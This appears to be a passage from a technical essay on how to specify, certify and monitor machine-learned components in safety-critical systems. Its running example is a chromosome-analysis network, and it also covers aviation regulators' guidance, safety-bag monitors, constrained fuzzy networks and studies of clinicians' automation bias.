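The validation set in the second row contains examples for comparing candidate networks during training, so "validation" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of engineering. Developers should not use the test set to compare candidate networks.

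Implementation steps are easy to overlook. Developers often convert a network to a simpler number format to make it run faster, which can change its classifications. Test results for the original network therefore may not apply to the converted one.

AMLAS covers mostly the same topics in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. It starts from the hazards of the whole system. At every stage, developers write an argument that links claims to evidence. For example, they might claim that the data contain enough pale stains and cite the measured darkness of every image. A reviewer can accept the measurements but reject the claim that there are enough pale stains.

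Both methods require some independence. The National Academies go further and recommend that a separate verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, and regard close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. If two laboratories each listed the faults to include, they would probably find omissions in each other's lists. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams have the same training, because they may overlook the same things.

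### A sample for chromosomes

A short specification of this kind might contain the following. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Use | Mark cells with a possible structural fault, for an analyst to confirm |
| Specimen type | Cultured blood cells from adults; no prenatal, bone marrow or tumour samples |
| Stain | Giemsa, the usual banding stain; at least 20% of the images in each of three ranges of measured darkness |
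| Resolution | At least 550 bands, as graded by two analysts |
| Sources | At least five laboratories, with similar shares of faulty cells for every combination of laboratory and stain darkness |
| Faults | A numbered list of gains, losses and rearrangements of at least 10 million DNA letters; a second list of harmless variants that count as normal |
| Minimum cases | 300 patients with each listed fault in the test set; no patient in both the training and test sets |
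| Labelling rule | Two analysts label each cell separately, without seeing the software's output |
| Reference standard | Microarray for gains and losses; fluorescent probes or optical mapping for rearrangements |
| Action on disagreement | A third analyst examines more cells; if the case remains unresolved, the team keeps it in the test set and reports it separately |
| Target | Sensitivity of at least 99% for each listed fault and specificity of at least 95% at each laboratory |

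This is much better than "recognise faulty chromosomes with an error probability of at most 1%". It settles many of the questions that the instruction leaves open, and an auditor could check most of it from records. Reviewers can also find gaps in the table, such as the lack of a rule for which label to use when the microarray shows a loss that neither analyst can see. Adding a sentence would fix this, as it did for the control law.

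The laboratory may be unable to meet the requirement for 300 patients when faults are very rare. It would then have to accept a weaker target or exclude those faults, but it would at least have to say so openly.

The table doesn't include a method for recognising a missing band in an image. The reference standard establishes whether the patient's DNA has lost a piece, which is better than relying on the analysts alone. But the network receives pixels, and the specification requires only that its answers agree with the reference standard often enough.

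### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

EASA has come closest to turning this approach into law. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that requirements passed down from the system to its parts may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned component, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process. Its framework calls for a declared operating domain, controls on how developers select and label data, and evidence that the system performs its intended function. So EASA wants a statement of behaviour for the system as a whole, but for the network it relies mainly on data and process.

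The rules are still under development. In November 2025, the agency published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation, but the conference paper from September 2026 does not list one. From June to 12 August 2026, the agency also consulted on a third version of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

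In the second version of its guidance, from March 2024, EASA tells developers to consider "poisoning" attacks, in which somebody alters the data to change what the network learns. When data serve as the specification, anyone who can alter the labels can in effect alter the requirements, so the data need the same protection as a signed specification.

The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* also acknowledges that existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. The first approvals in Europe may be for fairly well-defined tasks. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Engineers can later check whether an aircraft would have stopped in time or whether another one was nearby, but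 nobody can check whether a chromosome band is missing without further laboratory tests.

The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint working group on AI (EASA, 2025), which has been drafting ARP6983/ED-324 for aircraft and air traffic systems. According to its title, this is a process standard, so developers would use it to organise and document their work but would still have to specify the intended behaviour themselves.

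Paul and colleagues base their FAA-sponsored study, which is not FAA policy, on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the written description of the intended behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want. Correctness means that the product conforms to this description under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

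This scheme's sample requirements start with behaviour and then turn to data. At the system level, the software must compute the angle between the centre lines of the aircraft and the runway. The angle has a definite correct value, although the sample gives no tolerance and does not mention the sideways distance. One requirement for the network itself is that the training data include "all known" harmless variations of the input that can affect the output. Reviewers can compare the data with a list of known variations, but they cannot check for unknown ones.

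For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, and to specify, analyse and maintain the component's data sets. The requirements may include behaviour that engineers can state, such as the distance at which a car must detect a pedestrian. For other behaviour, the developers provide an argument based on data, testing and process.

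A chromosome network would usually be a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices describe the intended use, the source of their data, the reference standard, how they separated development data from test data, and how the device performs for different groups of patients. This is mostly a specification of data and process, plus measured performance. The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes. A laboratory supplier could use such a plan to state which new images and test results it would need before adapting its network to another stain.

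The International Electrotechnical Commission covers data in a separate document, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, which runs from planning to disposal and includes requirements for suitability, accuracy and completeness. A manufacturer could follow the document closely without having a definition of a faulty chromosome.

### What a compliant data set leaves open

The difference from a control law is clear in symbols. Let f be the learned function. A specification of behaviour has the form

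φ(x, f(x)) for every input x in the operating domain

where φ says whether the output is acceptable. A requirement on the data set D has the form

R(D)

and f does not appear in it. An accuracy target does mention f, but only through an average over many inputs. Two networks can therefore learn from the same approved data, meet the same targets and still disagree about a particular chromosome, much as the image networks that differed only in their random seed disagreed about photographs.

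A data set that meets every requirement in the sample could still contain a shortcut that the sample doesn't list. If analysts tend to centre a suspicious chromosome in the picture before they save it, the network could learn to treat a central position as a sign of a fault, even if the stain, resolution and laboratories are balanced.

The National Academies note that developers have to assume that the training data vary in every important way that new cases will, and cannot check this assumption before the system is in use. Paul and colleagues list, among their open questions, how to test efficiently whether data are representative when the operating conditions are complex.

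The National Academies conclude that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards". Their statistical basis gives rare events too little weight, so their accuracy may not hold in every condition. The Academies want developers to redesign these components to maintain a verified accuracy throughout their domain. This is a committee's judgement, not an experimental result, but the runway network's errors at night illustrate it. Dividing the domain into scenarios would expose such a weakness, but would not guarantee the right output for each image within a scenario.

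The written requirements are still useful after a failure. If the network misses a deletion in a pale image, investigators can check whether the domain included pale stains, whether the test set had enough of them and whether the analysts had followed the labelling rule. They may well find a requirement to correct, but they may also find that the developers met every requirement and the network was wrong anyway.

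### Process evidence in conventional certification

Defenders of this approach can reply that certifiers of conventional software also rely on process. The DO-178C guidelines consist largely of objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and keeping records. More critical software has to meet more objectives, and people independent of its developers have to check more of them. Testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates, so certifiers judge whether software is safe enough partly by how carefully its developers worked.

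Much of this parallel holds. An independent team can catch a mislabelled image for the same reasons it can catch a wrong line of code. Version control matters as much for data as for programs, since nobody can reproduce a result without knowing which images the developers used. In both cases, people also have to judge whether the written requirements meet the real need, as the Warsaw accident showed.

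The parallel is weaker when reviewers check the product itself. A reviewer of the motor controller can compare the code with the formula and notice that the programmer forgot to keep the running sum. Each step of conventional development produces something the reviewer can compare with an earlier statement of behaviour. In the W-shaped process, a reviewer can compare the images with the data requirements, but has no statement of the right verdict to check the weights against. Certifiers also have decades of experience with aircraft whose software was developed conventionally, but very little with learned components in critical roles.

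How much this matters depends on the task. The angle between an aircraft and a runway exists independently of any image, and a simulator can supply it exactly for as many images as the developers want. The developers can specify the right output precisely, even though they cannot write a rule for computing it from pixels. For chromosomes, a microarray provides a similarly independent answer, but it detects only gains and losses of DNA and costs much more per case.

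Even for the runway, Paul and colleagues thought requirements on the network and its data were not enough. They accept that the network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never seen, and that its own software cannot detect this. They therefore also required the flight management system, which receives the outputs of three such networks, to announce a failure if the outputs persistently disagree.

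## Checking or replacing the network with something that can be specified

Software can compare three estimates of an angle without knowing which is right, so engineers can specify that check exactly even though they cannot specify the networks. This suggests that engineers can instead write a trusted specification for a different part of the system.

In October 2000, Harper collected advice from four contributors to the safety engineers' e-mail debate for developers who had to put AI into a safety-critical product immediately. The developers should redesign the system without the AI. If the customer refused, they should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components that could block a dangerous action. If neither was possible, they should withdraw from the project. Peter Ladkin argued that the British Computer Society's code of practice obliged engineers to tell a customer when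 a request was beyond the state of the art. A customer who could not find a safety analyst would then have to give up "or face jail".

For the chromosome laboratory, redesigning without AI could mean using microarrays to find gains and losses of DNA, and analysts to find everything else. Withdrawing would mean the analysts carry on as before. The middle option, using conventional components to check the network, is the hardest to apply because the laboratory has to decide what they should check.

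### Splitting the task

One approach is to give the network only those steps whose results people can check. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls a subject "precise" to the extent that questions about it have definite answers, and "vague" otherwise. He imagines a network that analyses magnetic resonance scans and shows both the anatomy it has identified and the areas that look abnormal. A doctor can check the anatomy fairly precisely, but the abnormal areas are vaguer, and marking them may be useful only to direct the doctor's attention.

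A laboratory could divide its work in a similar way:

1. A network outlines every object in the image of a cell.
2. The network assigns each object to a chromosome pair or labels it as debris.
3. An analyst compares the outlines with the original image and corrects the arrangement.
4. An ordinary program counts the chromosomes, applies the laboratory's rules on mosaicism and writes the karyotype.
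5. An analyst examines the bands.

Anyone with basic training can see whether an outline contains one chromosome or two. The program in step 4 can have a complete specification, and testers can check it with invented cells.

The program will still give a wrong result if it receives wrong data. If the network labels a third chromosome 21 as debris, the program receives 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs and, following its rules correctly, reports a normal count. The laboratory can reduce this risk with another written rule that every outlined object must appear either in the karyotype or in a list of discarded objects that the analyst inspects. A further rule could forbid leaving any patch of stain larger than the smallest chromosome outside the outlines. Neither rule would detect two touching chromosomes that the network had outlined as one, so the analyst still has to look at the original image.

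Splitting the task helps much less with structural faults. A cell with a balanced translocation has 46 chromosomes and passes all these checks. The laboratory could split step 5 further, with a network marking the edges of every band and a program comparing the marks on the two chromosomes in each pair. Analysts could check the marks, but the program would again need arbitrary limits on stretching and brightness.

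### A monitor for the motor

Engineers can also restrict what the network's outputs can do without breaking up its task. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, describes a monitor called a safety bag. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reprints the relevant part of the standard's 2000 edition. A safety bag runs on an independent computer and has a different specification from the main computer. It only has to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". It blocks any step into an unsafe state and, if necessary, brings the system back to a safe one.

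Suppose a network replaces the motor's control law, and the owner requires that the shaft's speed never exceed 1.5. In the earlier model of the motor, a speed of v and a command of u produce a next speed of 0.9v + 0.1u. The monitor therefore lets a command through only if

0.9v + 0.1u ≤ 1.5, or equivalently u ≤ 15 − 9v

At a speed of 1, the highest permitted command is 6, so if the network outputs 8, the monitor sends 6 instead. A permitted command always exists, because a command of zero slows the shaft. A shaft that starts at a speed of 1.5 or below therefore never exceeds 1.5. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so this holds however badly the developers trained the network.

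The monitor does not ensure that the motor works as intended. If the network always outputs zero, the shaft never turns and the monitor never intervenes. The guarantee also depends on the motor's equation. If the real motor responds 20% more strongly than the equation predicts, a command of 6 at a speed of 1 raises the speed to 1.62. Engineers can allow for this by changing 0.1 to 0.12 in the rule, which lowers the permitted command at that speed to 5.

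Choosing a safe action is harder when doing nothing is also dangerous. The A320's locking rule worked much like a monitor, and at Warsaw it kept the spoilers retracted when the aircraft needed them.

A monitor that has to intervene often is also more likely to fail at some point. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, warns that AI may increase the demand on a conventional safety system. For example, a monitor that fails to act on one occasion in 1,000 would fail about once in 1,000 years if a controller needed it once a year, but about once in 10 years if a network needed it 100 times a year.

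Developers may also switch off a safeguard. Ladkin notes that the Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg had an automatic braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber had disabled it in favour of its own system, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

### Why the monitor does not carry over to chromosomes

Kurd and Kelly set out four criteria for a safe network. It must represent the intended function, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs and produce no hazardous outputs. They define a hazardous output as one outside "a specified set or target function", and suggest using monitors or bounds to prevent such outputs.

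For the motor, it is enough to specify a set of permitted commands, which at each speed contains those up to 15 − 9v. A chromosome network has only two verdicts, "normal" and "faulty", and the permitted set has to include both. "Normal" is hazardous only when the chromosome is faulty. To block it at the right times, a monitor would have to work out from the image whether the chromosome is faulty, which would require the target function. If engineers could write such a monitor, the laboratory could use it instead of the network.

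A monitor can still enforce rules that keep the network's outputs consistent with each other, such as the earlier one about three copies of chromosome 21. It could also prevent every missed fault by changing every verdict to "faulty", but the analysts would then have to examine every sample.

The laboratory could train a second network as the monitor. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues discuss adding several monitors to a network for camera-guided landing. Each monitor has a narrow job, such as detecting unfamiliar images. The worst error far from the airport is mistaking a motorway for a runway, while close to the ground it is missing an obstacle.

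Forsberg and colleagues also describe a small monitoring network that detected hardware errors in a larger network for recognising road signs. Such a monitor checks for corrupted calculations, so it would probably not detect a fault in a chromosome network that correctly calculated the result of a bad rule. They expect suitable monitors to be extremely difficult to design, and conclude that only the most valuable uses of networks in safety-critical systems are worth the effort.

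### Kurd and Kelly's constrained network

Another option is to build a network whose rules people can read. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) added constraints derived from hazard analysis to an existing design that combines a neural network with fuzzy rules. The behaviour of the resulting network, which they call a safety-critical artificial neural network, can be described in meaningful expressions. They argue that certifiers could accept it in highly critical roles, even with learning.

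A fuzzy rule applies to a degree instead of simply being true or false. For the motor, one rule might be "if the speed is far below the target, send 8 volts" and another "if the speed is near the target, send 1 volt". If the current speed fits the first rule to a degree of 0.25 and the second to a degree of 0.75, a typical fuzzy system takes the weighted average:

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.75 volts

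Learning can adjust the voltage in each rule. The output is a weighted average of these voltages, so it never lies outside their range. If engineers keep every voltage between 0 and 9, the output will stay between 0 and 9 for every input. Reviewers can read the rules and object to individual ones, and they can check the bounds without running the network.

This is close to having a control law, but it works for a limited kind of task. Kurd and Kelly present the network as a way to approximate non-linear functions, such as the relation between a few measured quantities and a command. An engineer can understand a rule about speed, but a chromosome image has thousands of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one of them would mean nothing to a cytogeneticist. The laboratory could use measurements such as length and band width as inputs instead, but another program would have to extract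 them from the image, and somebody would still have to decide which combinations indicate a fault.

The constraints can also reduce performance. Kurd and Kelly warned of this trade-off in their earlier paper, giving the example of a network that is allowed to learn during development but not in use. The network's safety argument then stays valid, but the network can no longer adapt to new conditions.

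### Declining doubtful cases

A network that cannot justify its verdicts could at least pass the doubtful cases to an analyst. Some reasons for declining are easy to write down, such as too few visible bands or too many overlapping chromosomes. For the rest, the laboratory can extend the earlier comparison of expected costs, P·M for the verdict "normal" and (1 − P)·F for "faulty". If an analyst's examination costs C and gives the right answer, the network should decline when

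min(P·M, (1 − P)·F) > C

If a miss is again nine times as bad as a false alarm (M = 9 and F = 1) and C is 0.2, the network should pass on every case whose probability of being faulty is between about 0.02 and 0.8.

This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the dangerous errors are those the network makes with high confidence. Forsberg and colleagues cite a comparison of several methods for estimating a network's uncertainty. All did better than the network's ordinary output probabilities, but none was best overall. The more cautious methods rejected more wrong predictions but also more correct ones.

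Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 1,000 images, and then declines to classify the 100 it is least confident about. If those 100 include 15 of the errors, the error rate on the remaining 900 images falls from 2% to about 0.6%. But if the network is confident in 15 of its errors, because a certain deletion was labelled normal in the training data, it will decline at best the other five, and the error rate will fall only to about 1.7%.

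The laboratory could also run several networks and accept no answer when their outputs differ. This resembles diverse programming, in which several teams independently write programs for the same task and a voting system compares the results. The Bureau of Indian Standards document allows a system with a safe state to require complete agreement and enter that state otherwise. Here the safe state would be asking an analyst. But diverse programming assumes that all the teams start from one specification, whereas these networks would share only the labels, including any mistakes in them.

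### How often people accept a wrong verdict

Most of these designs depend on a person noticing the network's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments that measured how well doctors do this. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

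In a second study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). The table shows how often readers in the first study rated a mammogram correctly, and how often readers in the second rated one of these brain scans as unremarkable.

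| Readers' experience | Mammogram, correct suggestion | Mammogram, wrong suggestion | Brain scan, no AI | Brain scan, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers of mammograms. The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones instead of with unaided reading, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping readers. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. Each brain scan figure comes from only 30 ratings.

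These studies mostly concern suggestions that the reader could see and question, whereas a missed chromosome fault is more like a cancer that the AI fails to mark. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If a network missed 10% of cancers, readers who caught 71% of those would leave 2.9% of all cancers undetected, and readers who caught 39% would leave 6.1%. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors.

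People can also make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who did and did not see an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with the suggestion and 19 of 47 (40%) without it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A study without such a comparison group would have attributed all 29 mistakes to the AI.

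The gains from correct advice can outweigh these losses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would improve average accuracy by being right more than about 26% of the time. But average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on the cases that matter most to a laboratory. Students gained 4.4 points overall, yet became 3.4 points less accurate on the X-rays that showed disease.

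The best evidence of benefit is MASAI, a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that Sánchez also reviews. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. Because MASAI took place in a real screening programme, it is much stronger evidence about overall results than the small experiments, which are more informative about what happens when the AI makes a mistake. The trial also shows that a network without a specification can be useful when people work with it.

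Sánchez suggests that AI helps when a reader can easily check its output by looking at a marked region, although nobody has tested this explanation directly. In the chromosome laboratory, an analyst can quickly check a warning that a particular band on chromosome 5 is missing. To check a verdict of "normal", the analyst has to compare every band of every pair, repeating the whole task. Human review will therefore probably remove false alarms more reliably than it finds missed faults.

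### Making the review more reliable

Training and warnings do not seem to be enough to protect clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced this effect, but it did not prevent it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

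Making readers more suspicious of AI advice would not fully solve the problem either, because they can also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

The laboratory could have analysts record their own verdict before they see the network's, so that the network cannot influence it, but this would save no time. Alternatively, the laboratory could mix known faulty cells into the routine work and require analysts to find, say, 95% of those the network has labelled normal. This sets a definite requirement for the review and would show whether analysts had stopped looking carefully.

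Such checks would also help the laboratory notice if its analysts lost their skill. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

A confirming laboratory test avoids the problem of human attention, but only for the samples that receive it. In the earlier example based on the Hong Kong test, a second test of the 87 flagged samples could rule out most of the false alarms. The one missed patient's sample would be among the 913 that passed, and would get no second test. If the laboratory also tested a random 5% of those samples, it would have a 5% chance of finding that patient. Over several years, this sampling could help the laboratory estimate how many faults it misses, but it would protect very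 few patients.

### What functional-safety guidance recommends

Current guidance on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs, is close to the middle option that Harper described. The IET expects that many AI systems will need a rule-based protective layer to keep them within safe limits, and says that physical guards or interlocks can contain the effects of wrong decisions. It advises against letting an AI assistant approve safety-related activities without human oversight, and doubts that people could trust AI enough to replace conventional safety systems with it. Where mistakes have minor consequences or a guard keeps people away from the machine, it accepts that the benefits may outweigh an occasional wrong decision.

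ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The second use corresponds to the motor with its monitor. The document is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC planned to develop it into a set of preliminary requirements, which was still a draft in 2026. The comment period for its third part, which gives examples of applications, closed in April.

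Ladkin criticises the 2024 report for assuming that AI consists of a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it. In an adaptive flight controller, the network itself issues the commands, so engineers must place any safety function between the network and the actuators that move the aircraft's controls.

When a system does use a model, Ladkin thinks engineers need to know which questions the rest of the system will use the model to answer, and to have an argument that its answers are accurate. In the chromosome laboratory, one such question is whether a band is missing. Ladkin thinks people can judge a model's accuracy on vague questions like this only from experience and from how well its answers agree with expert judgements and outcomes.
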